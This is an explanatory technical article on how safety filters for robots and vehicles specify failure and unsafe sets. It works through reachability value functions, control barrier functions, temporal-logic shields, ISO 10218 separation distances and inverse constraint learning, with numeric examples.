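# Specifying unsafe sets for safety filters: hand-written constraints and learned failure sets

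## What a safety filter is told to avoid

A safety filter is a program that sits between a controller and the machine it drives. Many times a second, the controller proposes an action, such as a steering angle or a motor torque. The filter uses a model of how the machine moves to check whether the machine could still avoid failure after that action, and replaces the action only if it could not. Researchers have put such filters on model cars, quadrotors, four-legged robots and robot arms. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes using them for conversational AI as well. In its example, a filter changes an assistant's reply so that it specifies a microwave-safe bowl.

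Filters appeal to engineers because they split the work. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, shows that with an ideal filter, one team could write the task controller without considering safety while another wrote the filter without knowing the task, and the machine would still perform as well as safety allows. But the filter's designers need a definition of failure.

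### Failure set and unsafe set

Control theory has separate terms for a car that has hit a wall and a car that is about to hit it and can no longer stop, though everyday speech calls both "unsafe". The design of a safety filter depends on distinguishing the two.

As an example, suppose a car is driving straight at a wall. Its state consists of the distance d from bumper to wall, in metres, and the speed v, in metres per second. Full braking decelerates it at 8 m/s². The *failure set* F is the set of states in which failure has already happened. Here it contains every state with d < 0, at any speed, because the front of the car has then passed the face of the wall.

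The *unsafe set* is the set of states from which no available action prevents failure. A car braking from speed v takes v/8 seconds to stop and averages v/2 on the way, so it covers v²/16 metres. It is therefore in the unsafe set when its distance d from the wall is less than v²/16. At 20 m/s the car needs 25 m to stop, so the filter must start braking at least that far from the wall. A car 20 m from the wall can stop with nearly 14 m to spare if it is moving at 10 m/s. At 20 m/s it can no longer avoid the wall, even though it hasn't hit anything yet and its sensors still show a clear gap.

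An action that breaks no constraint now can lead to a state where a breach is certain, which *Human-AI Safety* calls the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not hit anything yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. The unsafe set always contains the failure set, because a system that has already failed can no longer avoid failing, and it is usually much larger.

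How much larger the unsafe set is than the failure set depends on the dynamics, meaning the way the state changes under each action. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the failure set stays the same, but the unsafe set grows to d < v²/8, or 50 m at 20 m/s. For a robot among moving obstacles, Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, adds other influences, including the robot's heading, the range of its sensors and the motion of the obstacles. With so many influences, designers can rarely write the unsafe set down by inspection, as one can for the car, so they compute it.

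Designers also want the unsafe set to be exact, or close to exact, because a useful filter lets the robot go nearly everywhere outside it. A smaller safe region can be easy to find. In a static room, a robot that is standing still and touching nothing can stay safe by never moving, but Hsu and colleagues note that some customers may return such a robot. The largest region a filter could permit is everything outside the unsafe set, called the maximal safe set.

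### The margin function and the safety value function

To compute with a failure set, engineers turn it into a number. A *margin function* ℓ assigns a number to every state and is negative exactly on the failure set:

F = {x : ℓ(x) < 0}

Here x is the whole state. For the car, the designer can use ℓ(d, v) = d. This is a signed distance, the usual choice. Outside the failure set it is positive and equals the distance to the boundary, and inside it is negative. Only the sign of ℓ determines what counts as failure, so using 3d instead would describe the same wall and, after the computation below, give the same unsafe set. The designer can write ℓ as a formula or train a classifier on labelled examples and use its output as ℓ.

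The reason for using a graded number instead of a yes or no goes back to Rufus Isaacs, who worked on games of pursuit and evasion at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s. He showed that one can ask how close the pursuer gets instead of whether it catches the evader, and that the best strategies for this graded game are also best for the original one. Hsu and colleagues observe that a graded margin also helps a learning algorithm by providing information from near misses, whereas an algorithm that receives only a crash signal learns slowly and must crash to learn at all.

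The margin describes the present. The *safety value function* V describes the worst moment still to come: V(x) is the lowest margin the system will reach from state x if it takes the best evasive action from now on. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, write the equation for it in this form:

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over actions a of V(next state after a) }

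The inner part, V(next state after a), is the lowest margin still ahead once the system has taken action a. The maximum over actions selects the best evasive action, meaning the one that keeps this value as high as possible. The outer minimum takes the smaller of that result and the current margin, so a single moment of failure makes the value of the whole path negative. Without this minimum, a path that ran through an obstacle and out the far side could score well, because the margin would be positive again by the end. A state belongs to the unsafe set exactly when V(x) < 0.

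For the car, the answer is V(d, v) = d − v²/16, the gap that will remain once it has braked to a halt. We can check this at d = 30 and v = 20 with a time step of half a second. The formula gives V = 30 − 25 = 5. If the car brakes fully for half a second, it slows to 16 m/s and covers 9 m, so the new state has V = 21 − 16 = 5. If it coasts, it stays at 20 m/s and covers 10 m, so the new state has V = 20 − 25 = −5 and is in the unsafe set. Braking is the better action, and the minimum of the present margin, 30, and the value after braking, 5, is 5, which matches the formula.

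V appears on both sides of the equation, so a computer solves it by repetition. It starts with V equal to ℓ and repeatedly applies the right-hand side, and each pass accounts for one more time step. For the car at 20 m/s, with half-second steps, the starting guess marks only d < 0 as unsafe. The next pass marks every distance under 9 m, and later passes extend this to 16, 21, 24 and 25 m. Further passes change nothing, because the car has stopped by then. Control theorists call the resulting unsafe set the backward reachable tube, because it grows backwards in time from the failure set, and they call the whole procedure Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

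Gusts, worn motors and model errors also affect real systems. The usual remedy is to add a disturbance to the equation and assume that, after the controller chooses its action, the disturbance takes the worst value within stated bounds. If the car's brakes may deliver anything between 6 and 8 m/s², the computation assumes 6, and the boundary at 20 m/s moves out from 25 m to about 33 m.

V can never exceed the margin ℓ, because the smallest margin from now on is at most the present one. Derajić therefore writes V as ℓ minus a correction that is never negative. In the car example, the correction is the stopping distance, v²/16. The margin defines what counts as failure, and the correction accounts for the physics. Derajić trains neural networks to predict only the correction. However wrong a network's prediction is, it cannot make an obstacle count as safe, provided that ℓ represents the obstacle.

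### Switching to a fallback policy

Once V is available, the simplest filter allows a proposed action if it leads to a state where V is zero or more. Otherwise, it switches to a *fallback policy*, which takes the action with the highest V at the next state. For the car, that means full braking. The failure set affects V through ℓ before the car moves, and the filter uses only V while the car is driving.

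A filter that checks less often must brake earlier. With one check every half second, a car coasting at 20 m/s must start braking at any distance under 35 m, because it will travel another 10 m before the next check. With a hundred checks a second, the threshold drops to 25.2 m. A filter of this type intervenes as little as possible, but abruptly. Hsu and colleagues warn that a task controller that keeps pushing towards the boundary will trigger repeated overrides, making the machine chatter between the two policies.

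Computing V is the most computationally demanding step. The standard method stores V on a grid over all possible states, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. A neural network can approximate V, but this loses the guarantee unless a further check restores it. Model predictive shielding avoids V altogether. The filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback, and accepts the action only if the simulated run ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still. It also tests each simulated state against the failure set, checking whether d fell below zero at any point before the car stopped. A clumsy fallback, such as one that brakes gently, makes the filter intervene earlier than it has to.

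### Control barrier functions

A filter based on a *control barrier function* adjusts the proposed action instead of replacing it outright. The designer supplies a function h of the state and declares the states with h(x) ≥ 0 to be the safe set. The function qualifies as a control barrier function if at every state in that set the machine has some action u for which

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under u, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In words: h may fall, but the closer it is to zero the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, prove that any sufficiently smooth controller which obeys this inequality keeps the system inside the set, as long as the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary. The filter enforces the inequality by solving a small optimisation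 at each moment:

choose the u that minimises ‖u − u_task‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

Here u_task is the action the task controller proposed. For the many machines whose motion depends linearly on the action, this problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve fast enough to run inside a control loop.

For the car, h = d − v²/16 works. This is the same function as V, which Hsu and colleagues note always qualifies when it is smooth enough. Let b be the braking in m/s² and take α(h) = h. The inequality then becomes b ≥ 8(1 − h/v). At 20 m/s, it requires no braking at 45 m from the wall, at least 4 m/s² at 35 m, and the full 8 m/s² at 25 m. The car slows progressively, whereas the switching filter would have waited until the last moment and then braked as hard as it could.

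The obvious choice, h = d, is not a barrier function. The rate of change of d is −v however the driver brakes at that instant, so at high speed close to the wall no action satisfies the inequality. A barrier function must account for the physics as well as describe the failure set correctly, which is hard for complicated machines, so designers often settle for a smaller safe set than necessary. For example, h = d − v²/8 would still keep the car from hitting the wall, but at 20 m/s it would put everything within 50 m of the wall off limits.

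In a filter of this kind, the failure set F enters through the requirement that no state with h ≥ 0 lies in F. The failure set is easy to overlook because a designer may write h directly and never state F as a separate object. Ames and colleagues formally define a system as safe "with respect to" a set if it never leaves that set, and h determines what the set is. A prominent early demonstration of the method, similar to the braking car, came in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016). The paper applied the method to adaptive cruise control, where a car holds a chosen speed and keeps a safe distance from the car in front. Its quadratic program treats the distance as a hard constraint and gives up the chosen speed whenever the two conflict.

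### Shields built from a temporal-logic rule

Computer scientists came to the same problem from checking programs. They start from a rule written in *linear temporal logic*, which adds words such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives one of the simplest useful examples, □¬COLLIDE, which reads "always, not COLLIDE". Software can turn such a rule into a *shield*, a filter that blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a violation.

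Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe the construction for controllers that learn by trial and error. Software first translates the rule into an automaton, a finite diagram of situations with the forbidden ones marked. The designer supplies a second automaton, a coarse model of how the surroundings can respond to each action. The software combines the two into a game in which the environment picks the next observation and the controller picks the next action. The controller loses if the game reaches a forbidden situation. Solving the game gives the winning region, the set of situations from which the controller can avoid forbidden situations indefinitely, whatever the environment does. While the machine runs, the shield permits only actions that are sure to keep it in the winning region. For the car, the designer would divide distance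 and speed into small intervals, and the combinations outside the winning region would form a blocky, slightly enlarged copy of d < v²/16.

The same paper illustrates this planning ahead with a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow. Water can flow in at up to 2 litres a second, and the valve, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds. The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow would raise the level from 93 to 99, but from 94 to the forbidden 100. The limit of 93 is not written into the rule but comes from the game, just as the 25 m comes from the value function.

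Temporal logic can restrict a sequence of events, as the valve's three-second condition does. No single reading of the tank can show whether the controller has followed such a rule. The automaton includes recent history in its states, which turns the rule back into a set of states to avoid. A shield's failure set is therefore defined partly by the rule and partly by the code that decides from the sensors whether a word like COLLIDE is currently true.

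### What the guarantee covers

All three designs support the same kind of theorem. In the general form that Hsu and colleagues prove, the system never enters the specified failure set, whatever the task controller proposes, if three conditions hold. The system must start in a state from which the filter's check finds the fallback safe, the real machine must behave as the dynamics model allows, and the sensing must be as good as the filter assumes. Some versions bound the probability of failure instead of excluding it. Such theorems cover a particular system, under stated conditions, against "a specified class of catastrophic failures", so the review rejects the complaint that they promise absolute safety.

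The condition on dynamics is easy to violate in the car example. A filter computed for braking at 8 m/s² will start to brake 25 m from the wall, but on a wet road the car needs 50 m to stop, so it will hit the wall. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues has this condition built into its game. If the environment does something that the model ruled out, the game counts as won, because the shield's guarantee covers only behavior that the model allows.

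Much of the theory assumes that the filter knows the state exactly. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, point out that the robot's body and surroundings keep changing while it senses and computes; if it is approaching an obstacle at 20 m/s, a distance reading 0.2 seconds old is 4 m too long. Filters can allow for imperfect knowledge. Hsu and colleagues describe one for a robot in an unmapped building. It treats all space as a possible collision until the sensors confirm that it is free, and lets the robot move only where it could still brake to a stop within the confirmed region. Its safety guarantee depends on the perception software never marking occupied space as free.

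The theorem's conclusion is that the system will never enter the failure set, F. Reachability analysis computes the unsafe set and the fallback policy from F, but it does not compute F itself. Nakamura and colleagues describe a process in which a domain expert first defines safety by specifying F, and everything after that is automatic. The barrier function's safe set and the shield's rule also come from outside the method.

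The theory has one symbol for the failure set, but it helps to have two. F* is the *intended failure set*, the states that people want the machine to stay out of, and F̂ is the *specified failure set*, the states that the filter's designers have marked as failure, by hand or by learning. (Other papers use similar symbols differently. Hsu and colleagues use F̂ for a failure set enlarged to absorb tracking errors, and Alshiekh and colleagues use F for the safe states.) For the car, F̂ is d < 0. If people walk along the foot of the wall, F* may be d < 1, and a car that stops half a metre short has then failed without entering F̂. The margin function, the barrier condition and the shield's game all take F̂ as their input, and none uses F*, so the theorem still holds when the two sets differ.

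## Constraints written by hand

The most direct way to specify F̂ is with a list of inequalities. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on combining machine learning with control, gives the general form as g(x, u) ≤ 0, where x is the state, u is the action, and g returns one number per constraint. Because g is positive in failure and the margin function ℓ is negative, the engineer can set ℓ = −g for a constraint on the state alone.

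### From a hazard to an inequality

The engineer first chooses the state variables, since a constraint can involve only quantities in the state. She then lists the hazards, writes each as an inequality on those variables, and sets its threshold.

A circular keep-out zone is about the simplest case. Nakamura and colleagues use a small simulated vehicle that must stay out of a disc of radius 0.5 m. Its state is its position (p_x, p_y), measured from the disc's centre, and its heading θ. The failure set and margin are

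F̂ = {(p_x, p_y, θ) : p_x² + p_y² < 0.5²}, ℓ = p_x² + p_y² − 0.25

This margin compares squared distances, so it isn't a true signed distance, but it has the same sign as one. It doesn't depend on the heading, because a vehicle inside the disc has failed whichever way it points, but the unsafe set does. The vehicle moves at a constant 1 m/s and turns at no more than 1.25 radians a second, so its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 m. It must start turning about half a metre before the edge of the disc if it is driving straight at the centre, but it is safe right up to the edge if it is driving directly away.

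Limits on the machine itself can be written just as briefly. For a joint that can turn 170° either way from its middle position, the margin is ℓ = 170 − |q|, where q is the joint angle in degrees. For speed, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, caps "reduced speed" at 250 mm/s. The margin is then ℓ = 0.25 − v, with v in metres per second. If acceleration is the action that the controller chooses, a limit on it narrows the filter's options at each moment but marks no state as a failure.

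To combine several constraints, the engineer takes the smallest margin:

ℓ(x) = min{ℓ₁(x), ℓ₂(x), …, ℓₙ(x)}

The minimum is negative if any constraint is broken. Removing a constraint can raise the minimum but never lower it, so forgetting a hazard can only shrink the specified failure set. The filter then treats a failure as safe, which is a *false-safe error*. Setting a threshold too cautiously causes the opposite, a *false-unsafe error*, in which the filter treats a safe state as a failure.

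Some rules concern the order of events. Suppose a robot must stop when a person enters its cell, and must stay stopped until somebody presses a reset button. In linear temporal logic, the engineer can write

□(ENTRY → ○(STOPPED W RESET))

□ again means "always", and ○ means "at the next step", with each step long enough for the robot to brake. W, the "weak until", means that STOPPED must hold until RESET occurs, or forever if it never does. The ordinary "until" would also require somebody to press the button eventually, which the robot cannot make happen. To turn this rule into a failure set, the engineer adds one bit of memory to the state. The bit becomes 1 on the step after an entry and returns to 0 at a reset. F̂ contains every state in which the bit is 1 and the robot is moving.

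### The protective separation distance

When a person and a robot arm share a space without a fence between them, someone has to decide how close they may come while the arm is moving. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) addressed this in 2016 in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. One of its methods, speed and separation monitoring, requires the robot to keep a *protective separation distance* from every person. This is the shortest permitted distance between a person and any hazardous moving part, and it can be fixed or variable.

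Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person can move before the robot has stopped. S_r is how far the robot travels during its reaction time, before it starts to brake, and S_s is how far it travels while braking. C is the intrusion distance, which is how far a part of the body can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

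Suppose the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s and the robot moves towards the person at 1 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 s to react and 0.3 s to brake to a stop at a constant rate. The person covers 0.64 m in those 0.4 s. The robot covers 0.10 m before it brakes and another 0.15 m while braking, when it averages half its initial speed. The total is 0.89 m before adding the allowances C, Z_d and Z_r.

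The allowance C depends on the sensor. For a light curtain (a row of beams across an opening), *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* gives the rule C = 8(d − 14), where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain can detect. For d = 30, C is 128 mm, which brings the distance to about 1.02 m.

The figure of 1.6 m/s comes from another standard, ISO 13855. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), this standard fixes 1.6 m/s for a walking body and 2 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. Its current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), describes its approach speeds as time-tested, but leaves running, jumping and falling out of consideration. It covers people aged 14 and over. Changing only the assumed speed of approach gives:

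| Assumed approach | Person moves | Robot moves before braking | Robot moves while braking | Total before allowances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, 1.6 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 0.89 m |
| Reaching, 2 m/s | 0.80 m | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 1.05 m |
| Running, 3 m/s | 1.20 m | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 1.45 m |

If the robot starts to stop when a running person is 0.89 m away, they collide after about 0.23 s, while the robot is still moving at 0.57 m/s. This happens with the sensor, brakes and arithmetic all working correctly, so the assumed walking speed is part of the specification, even though it describes the person.

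The rule gained a firmer status in 2025, when the new edition of ISO 10218-2, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, absorbed most of the 2016 specification. Clause 5.14.5 covers speed and separation monitoring, and Annex L gives the distance calculation. Annex L is normative, so an installation must follow it to conform to the standard. Hartmann and colleagues explain that the 2011 edition named the method but did not explain how to implement it, and engineers had to take the formulas from the separate technical specification.

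In a working robot cell, a hand-written rule may depend on a single measurement. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells where a laser scanner monitors a protective field around the robot and a wider warning field around that. The robot stops if a person enters the protective field and runs at its normal speed if both fields are clear. If a person is only in the warning field, the robot's speed increases linearly with the smallest distance between them. With the boundaries at 1 m and 2 m, the robot would run at half its normal speed when a person is 1.5 m away.

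Strictly, the protective separation distance defines an unsafe set, not a failure set. The failure set is contact with a moving robot, and a robot 0.8 m from a walking person has not yet touched anybody. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* explains that the distance is the minimum at which the robot can still stop before a collision, so it already includes braking. An engineer who entered "closer than 0.89 m" as F̂ and then ran a reachability computation on it would count the stopping distance twice.

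Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, specify the failure set separately from the physics. Their barrier function is h = d_min − C, where d_min is the smallest predicted gap between person and robot during an emergency stop, and C is the minimum permitted gap. They set C to 0.25 m, which also allows for errors in predicting the person's movement. The specified failure set is therefore d < 0.25 m, where d is the gap between person and robot, and the prediction of d_min accounts for the physics.

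### Arguments for writing constraints by hand

A person can read a written constraint and dispute one line of it. Anyone who doubts the 1.6 m/s figure can look up its source and recompute the distance with another value. Himmelsbach and colleagues dispute a different part of the rule. Existing sensors don't distinguish driverless delivery vehicles from people, so the robot slows down for both. Because the rule is a written formula, they could propose amending it with a variable for the kind of object approaching. The distance would be shorter for vehicles, since hitting one risks only financial loss.

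Another advantage, as with the car on a wet road, is that the failure set does not depend on the dynamics. If the robot in the example took 0.6 s to brake instead of 0.3 s, the separation distance would grow from 0.89 m to 1.52 m, but failure would still be defined as contact. This matters when a factory replaces one machine with another. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* points out that a walking humanoid's stopping time depends on how it balances and where it is in its stride. The humanoid may also walk towards the person. The paper's engineers had to redo the physics and could give only a worst-case bound on the distance, based on measured stopping times, but they did not need a new definition of failure.

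Hand-written sets also suit exact or nearly exact solvers, such as the grid method for V and the game that produces a shield. Nakamura and colleagues ran the grid method on the vehicle and the disc, and used the results as ground truth for judging a learned filter. With such a solver, the engineer can distinguish an error in the calculation from an error in the rule.

### Hazards missing from the list

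A list of constraints covers only the hazards that somebody thought of. ISO says in the introduction to its 2025 standard that it cannot list every significant hazard, because robot applications vary too much.

Parma and colleagues compared two filters for a robot arm working near a person. Both enforced the separation rule and the joint limits, but the simpler one had no rule against leaving the planned path. In a 15,000-second simulation, the arm with the simpler filter strayed so far to avoid the person that it reached only 63% of its intended waypoints and swung into the operator's workspace. In a factory, such detours could also take it into fixed equipment. The other filter had an extra inequality that limited how far each joint could stray from the plan. With it, the arm reached 93% of the waypoints but completed fewer laps of the task, 789 compared with 994. The extra inequality fixed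 most of the problem, but someone first had to notice that the specification needed it.

Defenders of hand-written constraints answer that engineers can find hazards systematically, by asking at each stage of an installation's use what could hurt someone. The 2025 standard requires a risk assessment and includes an annex of significant hazards. Hartmann and colleagues report that the new edition adds a table to this annex for the tools on the end of the arm. The standard also directs attention to misuse that the installer could reasonably foresee. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* observes that although each risk assessment is specific to one installation, the same risks recur, so experience from earlier installations carries over.

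That reply is strongest for familiar machines in familiar places. The 2025 standard applies to workplaces where the operators are working adults. It excludes consumer robots and settings open to the public, and it does not cover the hazards of carrying molten metal or acid. A designer of a filter for a household robot can use the same method of analysis, but cannot assume the factory list is complete for a kitchen with children in it.

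### Missing variables and stand-ins

Engineers may know about a hazard but have no way to measure it. ISO contrasts a robot handling a small hot metal bolt with one handling a large box of paper tissues. If the state contains only positions and speeds, no inequality can distinguish a hot bolt from a cold one. Gao and colleagues note that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain. They also point out that a robot may complete every motion of washing a cup without getting it clean, so cleanliness needs its own test.

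One remedy is to add sensors and state variables. To tell people from vehicles, Himmelsbach and colleagues first considered a pressure-sensitive floor. They estimated a load of 25 to 60 kg under each of a worker's feet and 50 to 200 kg under each vehicle wheel. These ranges overlap, so weight alone could not always distinguish a person from a vehicle. They then tried thermal cameras, which could detect a person up to 4 m away.

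Better measurements of the person can also shrink the margin. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes systems that continuously measure a person's pose and calculate every position the body could reach. They let a robot keep working with a person about 0.2 m away. Parma and colleagues used the person's measured speed and acceleration instead of a constant 1.6 m/s. In their simulation, the robot completed 789 laps with their preferred filter and 41 with a conventional separation rule. Some of that gain came from letting the arm leave its path slightly, which the conventional controller could not do.

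However, each added variable brings new assumptions. Parma and colleagues assume that the person's acceleration stays constant while the robot stops. In their test on a real arm, the barrier function became negative when the person moved quickly towards the robot, sometimes while the arm was still advancing. The arm then braked or reversed, but could not do so instantly. Their mathematical guarantee of safety therefore holds only while the person moves as the model assumes.

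A rule may also measure one quantity as a stand-in for another. Distance is easy to measure, but whether a touch injures somebody depends on force, among other things. A soft arm moving slowly may brush a sleeve without harm, and a distance rule would forbid it. ISO's power and force limiting method allows such contact. As *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains, it limits the energy that the robot may transfer and converts this into a speed limit. If we treat the body part as a spring of stiffness k, with a maximum permitted force F_max, the limit is

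v_max = F_max / √(μk), where μ = m_r m_h / (m_r + m_h)

Here m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. If F_max is 150 N, k is 75,000 N/m and m_r is 10 kg, the speed limit is 0.73 m/s for a 0.6 kg body part that can recoil freely. If m_h is 40 kg instead, the limit falls to 0.19 m/s. The formula does not include distance.

Force is itself an indirect measure of injury. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Nelson Shea gives the example of a force-limited robot that handles a knife. She says this is not an acceptable collaborative application and needs proper guarding, because a push that would be harmless from a rounded gripper can cut from a blade. ISO wrote in 2016 that it expected the permitted forces to change, but Hartmann and colleagues found that the 2025 edition had kept them.

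When engineers doubt a stand-in, they often widen the margin. They may increase C or run the robot at a speed that would be acceptable in the worst possible collision at that station. The second approach is common, according to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, and it lengthens each work cycle. A wider margin helps when the measured quantity tracks the danger, as distance tracks the chance of a collision. It helps much less with the knife, which can still cut at half the permitted force.

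### Failures without a usable formula

Household tasks often require contact that a collision rule would prohibit. Nakamura and colleagues describe a robot arm that may touch, push and tilt the cluttered objects around it but must not topple them. A keep-out zone around every object would make the task impossible, and omitting the zones would let the arm knock everything over.

The engineer could try a limit on tilt instead. A uniform box 5 cm wide and 20 cm tall, if tilted slowly, tips over once its centre of mass passes beyond its lower edge, at about 14°. If the box is bottom-heavy, with its centre of mass 5 cm above the base instead of 10 cm, it can lean to about 27°. A limit of 14° would forbid harmless tilting of the bottom-heavy box, and a limit of 27° would let the uniform box fall. Falling becomes inevitable at these angles, so they belong to the unsafe set. The failure itself, an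 object lying on its side, is simpler to specify. An engineer can write it as a large tilt angle, provided that the robot can measure the tilt of every object, including those hidden behind others.

Spilling is harder to specify by hand. Nakamura and colleagues consider a robot arm that picks up an open bag of sweets. People can easily understand the rule "no sweets outside the bag" and recognise a spill in a photograph, but to calculate a margin from the rule, a program needs the position of every sweet and the shape of the bag's opening as the bag bends. The usual state variables include neither.

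An engineer could limit the bag's tilt and the speed of the lift, and very low limits might prevent nearly all spills. But the right limits would depend on how full the bag is, how wide it is open and where the gripper holds it. For example, pulling up on the bottom of the bag can cause a spill at a speed that would be harmless when pulling on the top. A list of such limits would describe ways of handling the bag that usually work, but F̂ would still not include the spill itself, which is the failure people care about.

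## Inferring constraints from safe demonstrations

In *inverse constraint learning*, software observes people or controllers doing a task safely and infers which states they were avoiding. The inferred set of states can serve as F̂. This method makes use of people's ability to avoid failures they can't define formally. For example, a person who could not write a formula for spilling sweets can usually still pick up an open bag without spilling any. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid terrain that would flip it over. An engineer would struggle to define such terrain, but a skilled driver can show where she is willing to drive.

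The demonstrator's recordings contain no rollovers, so the software receives only examples of safe states and has to infer the unsafe ones from the routes she did not take.

### A detour on a 3×3 grid

Suppose a woman crosses a room divided into a three-by-three grid, from the middle-left cell to the middle-right. She moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, and wants to arrive in as few moves as possible. She could get there in two moves through the centre, but she takes four, along the top row.

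| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | visited | visited | visited |
| Middle | start | not visited | goal |
| Bottom | not visited | not visited | not visited |

If the demonstrator wanted a short route but passed up a shorter one, a constraint must have ruled it out. The two-move route consists of the start, the centre and the goal. She stood in the start and the goal, so those are safe, and the centre must be forbidden. We cannot infer the same about the bottom row, because the detour along it takes four moves, as hers did, so she would have had no reason to prefer it even if it were safe.

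The conclusion about the centre rests on four premises. The software needs her *reward*, the quantity she tries to maximize, which here is minus the number of moves. She must pursue that reward optimally, or nearly so. If the software combines several demonstrations, the same constraint must have applied in all of them. And the demonstrations must cover the space well enough for every hazard to have blocked a better route, because a hazard that never did so would not have changed her behaviour.

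### Solving for the forbidden cells

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turn this argument into an integer program, a search for whole numbers that satisfy a list of conditions. Each cell z has an unknown O(z), which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is safe. The demonstration fixes the five visited cells at 0. The software then looks for cheaper routes that obey everything already known, such as the robot's dynamics and the required start and goal. Each cheaper route must contain at least one forbidden cell. The grid has only one cheaper route, which gives

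O(start) + O(centre) + O(goal) ≥ 1

Since O(start) and O(goal) are 0, O(centre) must be 1. The three bottom cells can take either value, so 2³ = 8 of the original 2⁹ = 512 possible forbidden sets remain. To find which cells must be unsafe, the software marks each unvisited cell safe in turn and checks whether a solution still exists. No solution exists with a safe centre, so the centre is in what Chou and colleagues call the guaranteed unsafe set. The bottom-middle cell remains undetermined because some solutions mark it safe.

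On a real robot, infinitely many routes score better than the demonstration on the task's objective, and finding them is the hardest step. Chou and colleagues sample them by starting from one such route and repeatedly changing it by a random amount in a random direction, keeping it physically possible and better-scoring than the demonstration. A long unsafe route is weak evidence, because any of its states might be the forbidden one. They therefore also vary only a short stretch of a demonstration, or even a single point, so that only a few cells could be forbidden.

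They tested the value of the cheaper routes on a 5×5 grid with a U-shaped obstacle, where 2²⁵, or about 34 million, forbidden sets were possible at the start:

| Demonstrations | Sets left, using visited cells only | Sets left, also using cheaper routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three candidate unsafe sets differed only in which of two cells they included. No shortcut in any task passed through just one of these cells, so further demonstrations could not distinguish between the sets.

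Chou and colleagues also prove a limit on their method. It can attribute a route's failure to one state only if all the route's other states are known to be safe, including the ones just before and after. The unsafe state is therefore at most one time step from a safe state. If a robot moves up to 10 cm per step, the method can identify only the outer 10 cm of an obstacle with certainty. A complete outer layer would be enough for a filter, since the robot could not jump across it, but the layer often has gaps. For example, beside a long straight edge, no shorter route enters the obstacle for only a single step, so demonstrations that minimise distance cannot prove that any particular state there is unsafe.

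### Choosing the most likely constraint

The integer program leaves the bottom row open, but a filter has to treat it as one thing or the other. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank the possible constraints by how probable each would make the demonstrations. They assume a demonstrator who usually, but not always, chooses well. The probability of a route is

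P(route) = e^R(route) / Z

where R is the route's total reward and Z is the sum of e^R over all permitted routes. Forbidding a cell removes routes from Z, which makes the remaining ones more probable.

On the grid, consider the routes of at most four moves that never revisit a cell. There is one of two moves and there are six of four moves. With a reward of −1 per move, the short route is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as each of the others. Her route along the top therefore has a probability of 1/(7.4 + 6), or 7.5%, if nothing is forbidden. Forbidding cells changes it as follows:

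| Forbidden cells | Routes left | Probability of her route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7.5% |
| Centre | 2 | 50% |
| Centre and bottom-middle | 1 | 100% |

The constraint set with the highest likelihood also forbids the bottom row, although she gave no evidence of a hazard there. Forbidding that row removes the only remaining alternative to the route she took, which always raises the likelihood. A more precise demonstrator would not help, because the top and bottom routes would still be equally good.

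Scobee and Sastry show that maximising the likelihood means ruling out as much of the behaviour expected without constraints as possible, while ruling out none of the demonstrations. On the grid, forbidding the centre removes 85% of the expected behaviour, and also forbidding the bottom-middle cell removes another 7.5%.

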